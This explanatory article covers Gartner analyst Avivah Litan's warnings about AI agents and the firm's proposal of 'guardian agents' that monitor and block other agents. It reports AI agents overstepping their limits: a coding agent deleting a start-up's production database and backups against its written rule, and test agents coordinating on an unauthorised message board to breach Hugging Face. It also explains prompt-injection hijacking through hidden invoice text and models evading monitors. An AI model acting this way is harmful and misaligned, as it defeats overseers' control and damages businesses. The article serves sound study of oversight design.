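# Avivah Litan on the risks of AI agents and Gartner's guardian agents

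## Who Avivah Litan is and how the guardian agent proposal arose

Avivah Litan is an analyst at Gartner, an American firm that sells research and advice about technology. Since 2024 she has warned companies about AI agents, programs that use an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions such as sending messages, changing records or making payments. She argues that agents do too much, too fast, for human staff to watch them. Gartner proposes guardian agents, AI systems that supervise other AI systems and can flag, change or block what they do. Litan and her colleague Daryl Plummer have been the main public advocates of the idea.

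Litan is a Distinguished VP Analyst at Gartner. According to the firm's staff page *Avivah Litan*, she works in an AI strategy team that Gartner formed in July 2024, within the group that serves chief information officers (CIOs). She started Gartner's coverage of AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM) and still leads it. AI TRiSM is Gartner's framework of technical tools that companies use to enforce their trust, risk and security policies across their AI models, applications and agents. Her background is in cybersecurity and fraud, and before Gartner she spent 15 years at the World Bank, where she managed financial systems and a staff of more than 100. Much of her writing on agents reflects this background, covering access rights, audit trails and the detection of odd transactions.

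### What Gartner sells, and to whom

Gartner took in $6.5 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. About $5.1 billion came from its Insights business, in which clients pay for research and access to the firm's experts. Conferences ($645 million) and consulting ($552 million) made up most of the rest. In the same report, Gartner says it has over 13,000 client organisations. Executives subscribe individually, and Gartner said in its filing for 2024 that a subscription typically runs for at least 12 months.

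Gartner helps CIOs, finance chiefs and heads of legal departments choose AI tools and manage the risks. It also advises the companies that make these tools on which products to back, how to bring them to market and what to charge. Gartner maintains that being a client never affects how it evaluates a vendor. That assurance does not cover the earlier decision whether to announce that a new kind of product exists and that companies need it. Such an announcement gives both buyers and sellers a new reason to pay for Gartner's advice. This is a reason to want support for the guardian agent from outside the firm, though it does not make the guardian agent a bad idea.

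How much readers can rely on a Gartner statement depends partly on the kind of document it comes from. A press release is free and short, and typically contains a headline prediction, quotations from an analyst and a reference to a paid report. A research note is such a report, signed by named analysts, and gives subscribers the fuller argument and the recommendations.

A Market Guide is also for subscribers, but it has the narrower purpose of describing a market that is still young and unsettled. Gartner says such a guide "does not rate or position vendors within the market" (quoted by the security company Orchid Security in a piece it contributed to The Hacker News, 2026). It names representative vendors instead. Mavrakis reminds vendors in *Market Guide Reprint Tips* that being listed reflects a company's presence in the market, not the quality of its product.

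Some paywalled Gartner reports are available free because vendors can license copies and give them away to attract customers. AgilePoint, a software company, offers readers a free copy of the 28-page *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* by Litan, Plummer and colleagues (2026). Mavrakis advises vendors who do this to pick out quotations that match their own marketing. Much of what the public sees of the guide therefore comes through companies that sell guardian agents or similar products, and the passages that help sales circulate most widely. One of those companies, Wayfound (2026), also reprinted Gartner's standard disclaimer that its research consists of opinions and "should not be construed as statements of fact".

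### AI agents and multi-agent systems

An employee who asks a chatbot how to handle a customer's refund request gets a draft reply, and nothing happens until the employee acts on it. An AI agent given the same request could look up the order, issue the refund, change the customer's record and send the email itself, and the employee may not see it happen.

Gartner sometimes uses "agent" more broadly than this. ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* reports four levels of agent autonomy that Gartner analyst Shiva Varma set out in May 2026. At the first level, an agent only reads, for instance to summarise a document for a user. At the second, it drafts emails or reports, and a human carries out any action. At the third, it can send messages or write data after a human approves each action. At the fourth, it acts alone within set limits, while people review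 the exceptions and the logs.

An agent on either of the two lower levels is hard to tell from a chatbot with access to company files, so a firm could truthfully report that it had deployed agents without letting them take any actions. Litan's warnings apply mostly to the upper half of the scale, though even a read-only agent can expose data.

In a multi-agent system, several agents pass work and messages to one another. An accounts department might use one agent to read invoices, another to check them against orders and a third to schedule payments. If the first agent misreads an amount, the others may carry the mistake through to payment before anyone looks. These systems became central to Gartner's case in 2025 because messages between agents are harder for people to follow than a single agent's exchanges with its user.

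### From Litan's article to the Market Guide

Litan published the core of the argument in September 2024, before Gartner had a public name for the remedy. Her article, *Gartner: Mitigating security threats in AI agents*, appeared in the trade publication Computer Weekly around the time of the firm's security conference in London. She began by observing that the dangers of an AI model used to lie in its inputs, its outputs, and the software around it. An agent adds a chain of further events, often invisible to the people responsible for it. This widens the threat surface, which is all the points where a system can be attacked or fail.

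She then asked companies to map everything their agents do and keep an audit trail that nobody can alter. She said they should also establish what normal behaviour looks like, flag departures from it, and correct violations automatically and at once, for example by redacting sensitive data or blocking access. She justified the automation by speed and volume: "humans alone cannot scale the oversight and remediation required". The tools would refer anything they could not resolve to people.

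The article does not contain the term "guardian agent", and Litan did not require the supervising tools to be AI agents. A fairly simple program can suspend a transaction that breaks a rule. The later proposal differs from such automatic controls by using AI to supervise AI, an idea that appeared in public a month after the article.

On 22 October 2024, at a conference in Orlando, Gartner issued its annual list of ten strategic predictions, on topics ranging from the removal of middle managers to private electricity grids. One prediction was that many CIOs would demand "Guardian Agents" to "autonomously track, oversee, or contain the results of AI agent actions". Gartner (2024) said these systems would build on existing practices such as security monitoring, data filtering and log review. Every quotation in the release is from Plummer, and Litan's name does not appear. Plummer argued that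 guardrails, security filters and human oversight would not be enough to keep the use of agents consistently appropriate. He is still the main spokesman for the series, and Gibson (2026), in *These are Gartner's top strategic predictions*, quoted him on the list that Gartner released in September 2026.

Tracking, overseeing and containing resemble the mapping, flagging and correcting that Litan had asked for in September. This suggests a common source inside the firm but does not show who coined the name. IT Brew, a technology news site, credits the term to Gartner without naming an individual.

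According to the notes to Gartner's undated podcast *Can AI Monitor AI?*, Plummer is a chief of research in the part of the firm that serves technology providers. Litan's team is in the part that serves CIOs. The proposal's two leading advocates therefore serve different clients, Plummer the companies that would build guardian agents and Litan the companies that would buy them. On the podcast, Plummer put the argument about numbers bluntly: "There are not enough humans to oversee everything that AI is doing."

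He was also the guest on an episode of Gartner's ThinkCast podcast about guardian agents, released on 11 March 2025. Gartner (2025) described them there as the next evolution of AI agents and said they would progress from checking quality to observation and then to protection. The firm ran the episode again on 19 August.

Litan joined Plummer as an author on *Guardians of the Future* (Litan and Plummer, 2025), a research note dated 24 April. The note addressed CIOs and covered the hidden risks of agents, the features of guardian agents, and the choice between buying and building them. It too reached readers who did not subscribe to Gartner, through the software company Markup AI.

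On 19 May the two analysts hosted a free one-hour webinar, Gartner's *CIOs, Leverage Guardian Agents for Trustworthy and Secure AI* (2025). The title addresses CIOs, but Gartner also promised to explain how vendors "must innovate" to supply guardian agents to a fast-growing market. Gartner cited client demand as part of the background, noting that searches on its website for agentic AI (AI systems that plan and act with little human direction) had risen by about 200% in the first quarter of the year. The rise shows that clients were curious about agents, but it is weak evidence of whether they had run into trouble with them.

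Gartner's press release of 11 June 2025 ties Litan more closely to the proposal than any other document. It opens with the firm's own forecast of the share of the agentic AI market that guardian agents would take by 2030 (Gartner, 2025). It then quotes Litan on why companies need guardian agents. She said that multi-agent systems communicate "at breakneck speed" and that people cannot keep up with the possible errors and malicious activity. It is easy to misquote the release by attributing the market forecast to Litan.

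Litan's quotation in the release also appears, almost word for word but unsigned, in Gartner's summary of the May webinar. The sentences may be her own words, which Gartner reused in the summary, or company text to which she put her name. Either way, she has publicly endorsed the argument, but the release and the webinar page are not two independent statements of it.

The release also broadened the definition of guardian agents. In October 2024, the term meant systems that would monitor and contain other agents. By June 2025, it covered both AI assistants that help a person review content and autonomous systems that can redirect or block an agent's actions. A product that checks the accuracy of AI-written text could now qualify, even if no agent was involved. Comparisons of Gartner's figures from different years need to account for this change.

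Plummer made the case under his own name later in 2025, in *Guardian agents: Stopping AI from going rogue*, also in Computer Weekly. He compared guardian agents to sentinels and repeated the June forecast, again attributing it to Gartner. Gartner had called guardian agents "not merely an option but a necessity" on its webinar page. Plummer was more careful, describing them as an emerging concept and writing that they "aren't a silver bullet" and work only as one layer among several protections. He advised companies to begin by finding out which agents they already had and what those agents could reach, the same starting point Litan had used a year earlier.

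Gartner published the Market Guide on 25 February 2026. Its seven authors are, in order, Litan, Plummer, Carlton Sapp, Dionisio Zumerle, Tom Coshow, Max Goss and Lauren Kornutick. AGAT Software, one of the vendors in the guide, reported that the guide defines guardian agents as a blend of AI governance and runtime controls within the AI TRiSM framework. A runtime control is a check that operates while an agent is working, before or as its action takes effect. The definition returned the focus to supervising agents and placed the subject inside the framework whose coverage Litan had started. That definition and her place as first-listed author are the best public evidence of her influence on the proposal, although no single sentence in the guide can safely be attributed to her.

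In a March 2026 interview with IT Brew, Litan said guardian agents make sure that AI agents "stay on track, do what they're told, are not hijacked by bad actors" and have limits on what they can do. She added that any company embracing AI agents needs guardian agents.

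## How AI agents can harm the companies that use them

Litan first argues that AI agents create a wider threat surface. In December 2024, Vella reported a more specific version of this claim in *Agentic AI Set to Rise, With New Cybersecurity Risks*, writing that operators by default can neither see nor stop the chain of events that an agent sets off.

An agent handling a customer's complaint might order a refund and tell the warehouse to send a replacement. The refund changes the accounts, and the warehouse order may lead to a purchase from a supplier. Any of these steps can be wrong even if it runs without a technical fault, and each department may see only its own part.

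"By default" here means that companies cannot follow their agents unless they set up the means to do so. Security MEA's *Mitigate Emerging Risks and Security Threats from AI Agents*, an undated version of Litan's argument, goes further and describes the chain as "inherently" invisible and uncontrollable. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because if the stronger one were true, Litan's own advice to map and log what agents do would be pointless.

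Agents are also harder to predict than older kinds of automation. David Brauchler of the security firm NCC Group explained why to Ramesh, in *What Enterprises Need to Know About Agentic AI Risks*. A conventional program's reliability depends on the fixed rules it follows (when X happens, do Y), whereas an agent's behaviour depends on its training and the text it receives. Good training makes correct behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

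### Litan's seven risks

Litan's list in the Security MEA article begins with data leaks, which can happen at any point in the chain. Even without an attacker, an agent might copy a customer's bank details into a support ticket that an outside contractor can read, or paste part of a board paper into a web search. Litan told Ramesh that poor connections between systems had already led agents to leak sensitive information. A leak takes the data out of the company's control and may also lead to legal claims and lost customers.

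Her next concern is runaway use of resources. An agent that keeps retrying a failed step, or two agents that keep answering each other, can use so much computing capacity that other users lose access. If the company pays its cloud provider by usage, the loop also increases its bill, which Litan calls "denial of wallet". This can happen without any malice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how sustained activity by agents in training and testing knocked out an internal software server on 4 July 2026.

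Litan groups two dangers under unauthorised or malicious activity. An agent may do something its owner never intended, or an outsider may take control of it. The company can lose money, records or customers in either case, but the two dangers need different defences, as the invoice example below shows.

Coding errors are a risk because many agents now write software. An agent building a customer website might leave out the check that stops one customer from opening another's records. The site would work normally in a demonstration but expose private data once it went live. In her Computer Weekly article, Litan also warned about errors in the code of the agents themselves.

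Agents can worsen the older problem of malware in third-party code. Programmers routinely build on free software libraries, and attackers sometimes hide malware in them. When an agent picks and installs a library by itself, it skips a step where a programmer might have noticed something odd. Litan warned that such malware can damage ordinary computer systems as well as AI ones. At its security conference in June 2026, Gartner (2026) listed attacks through third-party software among four threats in which attackers have a significant advantage.

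Litan also objects to developers who write their own passwords or access keys into an agent. She calls this common with low-code tools, which let people build software with little programming. An attacker who extracts the key gets whatever access the developer had. The agent has that access too, so its mistakes can affect systems unrelated to its task. This breaks the rule of least privilege, that a program should get only the access its task needs.

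The last risk is the spread of malicious code. Many agents look up company documents before they act, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If an attacker slips a malicious file into the document store, every agent that retrieves it may act on it, and the company then has to trace and clean many systems. Brauchler's example was a compromised logistics agent that passes harmful commands along a supply chain.

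One incident can involve several of the seven items, because some are causes, such as embedded credentials and third-party code, and others are results, such as data leaks and inflated bills. Litan does not estimate how often each occurs or what it costs. A company can use the list to check an agent before putting it into service, but not to decide which risk to spend money on first.

Gartner's press release of June 2025 adds dangers that agents meet outside the company. An agent looking for a cheap supplier could order from a fake shop, or collect false information from a criminal website and act on it later. Neither requires anyone to break into the company's systems. The release also warns of stolen credentials and of agents that deviate from their purpose because of "internal flaws or external triggers". A year later, Gartner analyst Dennis Xu pointed out that an agent can update itself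 while running. A security review done before launch may therefore no longer describe the agent in use.

### Rogue agents and hijacked agents

The word "rogue" is more useful if it is kept for an agent that acts outside what its owner intended or allowed when no outsider is steering it. A hijacked agent is one that an outsider has taken control of. News coverage often uses "rogue" for any agent that does damage.

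Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and pays them. It receives an invoice for $1,840.00, misses the decimal point and pays $184,000. The agent has gone rogue only in the narrow sense that a reading error led it to pay the wrong amount.

A week later, a fraudster sends an invoice that appears to come from the same supplier, again for $1,840. It includes white text on a white background, which a person would not notice but the agent reads. The text says that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent pays the fraudster, who has hijacked it without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

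This attack is a form of prompt injection, in which someone manipulates the text an AI model receives in order to change its behaviour. It works because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the contents of a document as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* gives a similar example of an untrusted document containing a hidden instruction to forward invoices.

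A limit of $10,000 per payment would have stopped the overpayment but not the fraud. A list of approved bank accounts would have stopped the fraud, but it would have missed the overpayment because that money went to the right supplier. An honest supplier can return the extra money, whereas a fraudster will move it and may try again. Yet the company's payment log would look much the same in both cases, with an authorised agent using valid credentials to pay an invoice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there.

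Attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations, according to a 2026 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that The Hacker News reported. That figure is not specific to agents and does not measure the resulting damage. Xu also said that attacks through planted text are hard to automate, because someone has to place each malicious email or website by hand. Still, one malicious website can affect every agent that visits it.

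### The argument that humans cannot keep up

Litan concludes from all these risks that companies must automate oversight, because agents act too fast for people to step in and take too many actions for people to review.

If the invoice agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, reviewing a day's actions takes about 16.7 hours, or more than two full working days. Ten such agents would need about 21 reviewers working eight hours each without a break, and their wages would reduce or wipe out the savings that justified the agents.

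Thirty seconds may also be too little time for a review. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends that companies assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. A trained clerk might check a routine invoice in thirty seconds, but not a disputed one that refers to a long contract.

Agents' speed is a separate problem that hiring more reviewers does not solve. A reviewer who reads the log an hour after a bad payment can discover it but not prevent it. BCG, a consulting firm, warns that an agent could repeat an error thousands of times before anyone stops it, whereas people usually catch a colleague's mistake sooner. Security Point Break (2026) adds that one wrong change can set off further processes before a person notices.

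Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because a company could also give people less to oversee. It could cap the agent at 200 payments a day, which would cut the review time to 100 minutes. It could let the agent pay only accounts on an approved list. Or it could require human approval only for large payments and new accounts. If 100 of the 2,000 daily actions needed approval and each took two minutes to check, one person could finish in three hours and 20 minutes.

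These limits have drawbacks. A cap makes the agent less useful, and an approved list delays payments to new suppliers. Requiring approval only for high-stakes actions leaves the other 1,900 unchecked, and many small errors can add up to a large one. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are high-stakes. Even so, since companies could use these limits, Litan's argument must also assume that they will not accept slower, more restricted agents.

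Some evidence supports that premise. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, describes security chiefs who are struggling to keep agents with excessive access from causing harm. The title suggests they also want to preserve the agents' value. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and cautions that having a person review or approve what agents do, known as human in the loop, is not always advisable.

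Other organisations accept limits on agents' autonomy. Rakesh Jain of the hospital group Mass General Brigham told Fortune (2025) that agents can speed up decisions but that humans have to make the final ones. The third of Gartner's four levels of autonomy also requires a person to approve each action. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes full autonomy on principle, citing security and safety risks and people's misplaced trust in agents.

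How much oversight a company needs also depends on how many agents it has. When Gartner polled 147 CIOs and other IT leaders at its May 2025 webinar, only 28% had deployed any agents and 4% had more than a dozen, so most did not yet face the predicted shortage of human reviewers. By February 2026, 80% of Fortune 500 companies were running active agents, according to Microsoft figures cited by TechTarget. That figure shows wider use, but it doesn't measure how many agents each company had or how freely the agents could act.

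Some researchers share Litan's doubts about human review but propose different remedies. A talk at Oregon State University, *The Oversight Fallacy*, drew on fieldwork with scientists who use agents. The speaker described a gap between what users ask for and how agents pursue it, and said that keeping a human in the loop is not enough to address it. The speaker's alternatives were auditing agents' work afterward, monitoring it in real time, and steering agents as they work. People would still have a substantial role in all three.

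### PocketOS, April 2026

A coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the date as 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, which is used for testing, when it hit a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

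According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live customer data. Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, so one command destroyed both. The outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy while its founder, Jeremy Crane, spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the lost data after two days.

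Nine seconds is too short for a person to notice a mistake and intervene, so the case supports Litan's point about speed. It does not support her point about volume, because the damage came from a single command, which a person could easily have reviewed if Railway's system had required confirmation.

In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs traces the failure to the agent's production-level access, which let it change the systems customers were using. Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. He called for stricter confirmations, access keys with a narrower scope, proper backups and guardrails for agents. Most of these are ordinary precautions that don't require an AI supervisor.

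The agent did have written rules. When Crane asked what had happened, it admitted that it had guessed, and quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation for almost anything. If the quotation is accurate, though, PocketOS was relying on an instruction that the agent could ignore, rather than a restriction on its access, which it could not have ignored. In the terms used here, the agent was rogue, and no outsider was involved. The most relevant item on Litan's list is the misuse of credentials.

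### Hugging Face, July 2026

The second case was much larger and arose during a test by OpenAI, not in ordinary company use. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model that it did not intend to release.

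According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. The volume is relevant to Litan's argument because one person spending 30 seconds on each item would need about 583 hours to review them all. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in total at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for the research organisation METR, as described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

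Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the attack the next day, a week after the main attack. OpenAI builds and monitors these systems, yet it could not see the chain of events its agents had set off. This strongly supports Litan's claim about visibility.

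Speed explains less of the failure than poor communication inside OpenAI. Agents had left the first message on an internal server on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Staff had about six weeks between the late-May observations and the attack, and they could have used that time if they had communicated better.

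OpenAI has since called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves." It is spending more on automated monitoring, isolating its test systems more strictly and restricting their internet access. In describing its August webinar *Defending Against Rogue AI* (2026), Gartner called strong security fundamentals the best preparation for future attacks, but also urged companies experimenting with agents to address the added danger of autonomous hacking.

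Few companies run tests like OpenAI's. Alspach (2026) notes in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* that such cases may not apply broadly to businesses that do not test advanced hacking models. An invoice agent, for example, is unlikely to work alongside thousands of other agents on a hacking exercise. But Hugging Face was not running the test either, so agents can harm a company that neither owns nor supervises them.

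Evidence on how quickly ordinary companies could respond is thinner. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten of the IT leaders surveyed believed they could find and remove rogue agents, but only 26% expected to gauge the effects within minutes. The survey measured confidence rather than performance in a real incident, and WanAware has a commercial interest in the gap between the two figures.

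## How guardian agents are meant to work and where they can fail

The three controls Litan described in 2024 are mapping agents' activity, detecting anomalies and correcting them automatically. They build on one another, because software can recognise unusual activity only once the map shows what is normal. In the Security MEA version of her article, she says companies can build such tools themselves or buy them from firms such as Apex and Zenity.

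She also says that when software cannot correct a suspicious action, the tools should suspend it and queue it for a person to resolve. Suspending a payment keeps the money from leaving the bank before someone reviews it, which merely flagging the payment may not do. But each false alarm holds up legitimate work until someone looks at it.

### Reviewers, monitors and protectors

In June 2025, Gartner sorted guardian agents into three types. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what agents do, so that a person or another AI system can follow up. Protectors change or block actions and permissions while an agent is working. Monitors roughly match Litan's mapping and detection, and protectors match her automatic remediation. Reviewers have no close counterpart among her three controls.

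The types overlap in practice. In Computer Weekly, Plummer gives the example of a guardian agent that checks AI translations before they reach the reader. Gartner's definition would make this agent a reviewer, but he calls it a protector, apparently because it checks the text before it goes out. Whether a product can stop an action matters more to a buyer than which of the three names it has.

Gartner expected guardians to take on these powers gradually. Its undated web page *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* describes a first phase, quality control, in which guardians check that AI systems produce accurate output. In the second, observation, they also explain how those systems reach their results. In the third, protection, they detect and shut down rogue AI before it does damage. Gartner advises companies to start with processes that need oversight but are not critical to the business.

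This order is prudent because a protector's mistake can halt the business, not just waste someone's time as a monitor's would. But it delays the benefit Litan stresses most. A monitor at PocketOS would have recorded the nine-second deletion of the database without preventing it. Her argument about speed supports only guardians that can block actions by themselves. OneReach.ai, which sells software for building agents, says most organisations start with reviewing and monitoring and are still working towards protection.

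### What Gartner required in 2026

In its February 2026 Market Guide, Gartner moved the definition back towards agents: "Guardian agents supervise AI agents, helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries" (quoted in The Hacker News). Checking AI-written content, part of the 2025 definition, remained as a product category. Baxter-Read (2026) notes in *Who's Watching Your AI?* that Gartner listed her employer, Markup AI, under "AI content governance", a category for tools that scan, moderate and rewrite AI output.

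Gartner now requires three capabilities of guardian agents. Much of the public detail about these capabilities comes from an unsigned wiki about AI security, in a summary titled *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)* and a page titled *Guardian Agent*.

Visibility and traceability means that a company can find all its agents, including those that staff set up without permission, and follow what they do. The guardian keeps a catalogue of agents, a map of their connections, a record of their owners, and logs that reveal tampering. Continuous assurance means repeatedly checking that each agent remains secure and compliant, for instance by staging attacks on it. Runtime inspection and enforcement means comparing an agent's actions, while the agent works, with its goals and the company's policies, and automatically blocking an action when the guardian detects a violation with high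 confidence.

The first and last of these capabilities resemble Litan's 2024 controls. The main addition is continuous assurance, which responds to Xu's point that an agent may change after its security review.

According to the wiki, a product must have all three capabilities to count as a guardian agent, and most vendors offer only one or two. AgilePoint reports that Gartner similarly found that none of the largest cloud providers has a complete solution. The guide still lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its representative vendors.

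The wiki also reports that Gartner wants guardians to check an action with the cheapest method first. They would apply fixed rules, then compare the action statistically with past behaviour, then have an AI model judge it.

Fixed rules alone would stop both of the invoice agent's earlier bad payments. Statistics would help when a supplier that usually bills once a month sends six invoices in a week, each just under the payment limit. If a supplier wrote to say that a merger had changed its bank details, an AI model might be useful for reading the letter and comparing it with earlier correspondence.

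OneReach.ai says rules alone settle most events, though it gives no figure. It divides the last stage between a small AI model for moderately unclear cases and a large one for the hardest. It warns that sending everything to the large model would make a guardian slow and expensive and could turn it into a new bottleneck.

Gartner allows exceptions to this order. *Guardian Agent* reports that a guardian may go straight to an AI model when the context is complex, the user has raised suspicion before, or the stakes are high, as with a command on a live production system. The exception for high stakes is questionable. A rule requiring human confirmation, the safeguard missing in the PocketOS case, applies however well an agent justifies its plan, whereas an AI model might accept the justification. A company could use both, but skipping the rule to save time makes little sense when an error can't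 be undone.

According to the same wiki page, a program that uses only fixed rules would not be a guardian agent in Gartner's sense, even if it did the same supervisory work. A company deciding whether to buy a guardian agent therefore needs to know how many of its problems would remain if it used only rules and ordinary statistics.

### The case for an independent layer

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Salesforce are building guardian functions into their agent platforms. Gartner argues that companies also need their own layer of guardians that works across all platforms, because a provider's controls typically don't extend beyond its own cloud.

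Suppose the agent that reads invoices runs on Microsoft's cloud and the agent that schedules payments runs on Amazon's. Microsoft's controls can confirm that the first agent was allowed to open the invoice, and Amazon's can confirm that the second was allowed to make a payment, but neither covers the whole path by which an account number in white text became a bank transfer. A guardian with access to both clouds could trace it. Providers can agree to extend their controls to one another's clouds. The guide, as quoted in the wiki, calls interactions between agents on different clouds "completely ungoverned" without such agreements.

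Gartner's second reason, which Holistic AI quotes from the guide, is that companies need independent guardians to enforce their own policies on acceptable use. For example, a cloud provider may block dangerous content in general without knowing that a particular customer forbids payments to new suppliers in the last week of a quarter.

An independent guardian is hard to build because it can inspect only the activity that platforms let it see, and Gartner acknowledges that they still lack standard interfaces. Orchid Security, which wrote the Hacker News piece, describes the trade-offs between designs. A gateway, a single checkpoint for all agent traffic, is ineffective if some traffic bypasses it, and can give "false comfort". Modules inside an agent platform can act faster but do not cover other platforms. Separate oversight products that collect logs are the easiest to start with, but many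 of them observe more than they intervene.

Orchid and Holistic AI both sell products in this market and gain if buyers accept the argument. Buyers can check the argument's main premise by asking each provider which outside agents its controls cover. A company that runs all its agents on one platform has much less reason to pay for another layer.

### A guardian for the invoice agent

Invented figures can illustrate how much work a guardian could save. Suppose the invoice agent takes 2,000 actions a day, ten of them bad, and the guardian catches 95% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

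On an average day, the guardian agent catches 9.5 of the ten bad actions, so it misses one every two days. It also wrongly flags 19.9 of the 1,990 good actions, so about two-thirds of the 29 or so daily alerts are false. A person who spends 30 seconds on each alert can review them in about 15 minutes. Reviewing all 2,000 actions at that pace would take 16.7 hours.

Most alerts are false because good actions outnumber bad ones by 199 to one, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces more alerts than there are bad actions to find. The results change considerably with the assumptions:

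| Assumption | Alerts per day | Share that are false | Review time | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 29 | 68% | 15 minutes | One every 2 days |
| Only one bad action a day | 21 | 95% | 10 minutes | One every 20 days |
| Guardian flags 5% of good actions | 109 | 91% | 55 minutes | One every 2 days |
| Two guardians with unrelated errors, either of which can raise an alert | 50 | 80% | 25 minutes | One every 40 days |

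Thirty seconds is probably too short for these reviews, since the guardian sends human reviewers the cases that look odd. At five minutes each, the original 29 alerts would take about two and a half hours. That still saves a lot of time, which supports Litan's claim that automation can reduce the human workload.

False alarms take up the reviewer's time, and if the guardian suspends every action it flags, they also hold up about 20 legitimate actions a day. A reviewer who finds that most flagged actions are harmless may start approving them without reading the alerts. Gartner (2026) warned in May that excessive restrictions on simple agents slow down work and encourage "shadow development", in which staff build agents outside official channels. The guardian may not monitor those agents at all.

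A 95% detection rate is plausible. The wiki's summary of the Market Guide credits LlamaFirewall, a set of free tools for protecting AI agents, with catching 97.5% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But a filter's score on a test of attacks does not show how well a guardian would judge payments. A rate measured on accidental errors also would not hold against a fraudster, who can keep changing an invoice until one version gets through and then reuse it. The rate also leaves out the size of the loss, and one missed payment could be worth more than all the payments the guardian stopped that month.

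### Guarding the guardians

"AI agents simply can't be trusted to follow instructions as intended," Gartner wrote in the Market Guide, according to Holistic AI. If this is true, it is a reason to supervise agents, but also a reason to doubt guardian agents, which are AI agents themselves.

As the calculation assumed, a guardian can be wrong without being attacked, but it can also be attacked through the material it checks. When a guardian reads an invoice to decide whether a payment is proper, it also reads any white text in the invoice, so the fraudster can write that text to mislead both the guardian and the agent. OneReach.ai calls prompt injection against supervising systems a documented threat. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra could evade the company's monitors, mostly in adversarial tests.

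A guardian needs authority over other agents to stop them, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. A faulty guardian could also halt every agent in the company at once.

IT Brew reported that Litan and her co-authors wrote in the guide that guardian agents without independent safeguards "could inadvertently introduce new errors, vulnerabilities, or compliance challenges". Their answer is metagovernance, a set of controls on the guardians. *Guardian Agent Metagovernance (Guards for the Guardians)*, from the same unsigned wiki, lists five such controls.

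The first control restricts the guardian's access. The invoice guardian would have its own account, with permission to read invoices and hold payments but not to make them. The wiki's author adds that the guardian should never log in as the user it supervises, because their actions would then be mixed up in the logs. The second control filters the guardian's inputs and outputs, for example by removing hidden text from an invoice before the guardian reads it.

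The third, sandboxing, restricts the guardian to approved functions and limits how many actions it can take in a given time. It also lets staff test the guardian's decisions without putting them into effect, and provides a way to reverse them. The fourth is continuous monitoring of the guardian, so that a sudden jump in blocked payments alerts someone. The last is a permanent, time-stamped log of everything the guardian does.

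Most of these controls do not need another AI agent. Ordinary software can block the guardian from the payment function, whatever the guardian's AI model concludes, and can limit how many agents the guardian suspends in an hour. This partly answers the objection, because an attacker who takes over the invoice guardian still cannot use it to send money.

The attacker can, however, get the guardian to let a bad payment through. Restricted access and sandboxing limit the damage from what a guardian does, but they protect much less against what it fails to do. Filtering may help, but a filter that relies on an AI model raises the same doubts as the guardian. The log would show what happened only after the money had gone, and recovering a payment from a fraudster is harder than reversing the guardian's decision.

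A second guardian may add less protection than the last row of the table shows, because that row assumes that the two guardians make unrelated errors. If both use the same AI model or read the same misleading document, they may well miss the same payment, and the real result would be closer to one miss every two days than one every 40. Gartner recommends "multiple guardian agents performing separate but integrated oversight functions", but its argument for independence is about who controls the guardian. A guardian that is independent of every cloud provider can still share a weakness with the agent it supervises.

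The wiki's author accepts that the chain of supervisors has to end somewhere and proposes putting at the top a small, narrowly limited guardian that people audit on a fixed schedule. The proposal is not Gartner's, but it is a reasonable reading of what metagovernance implies, since someone has to set the guardian's permissions, respond to alerts about it and read its logs.

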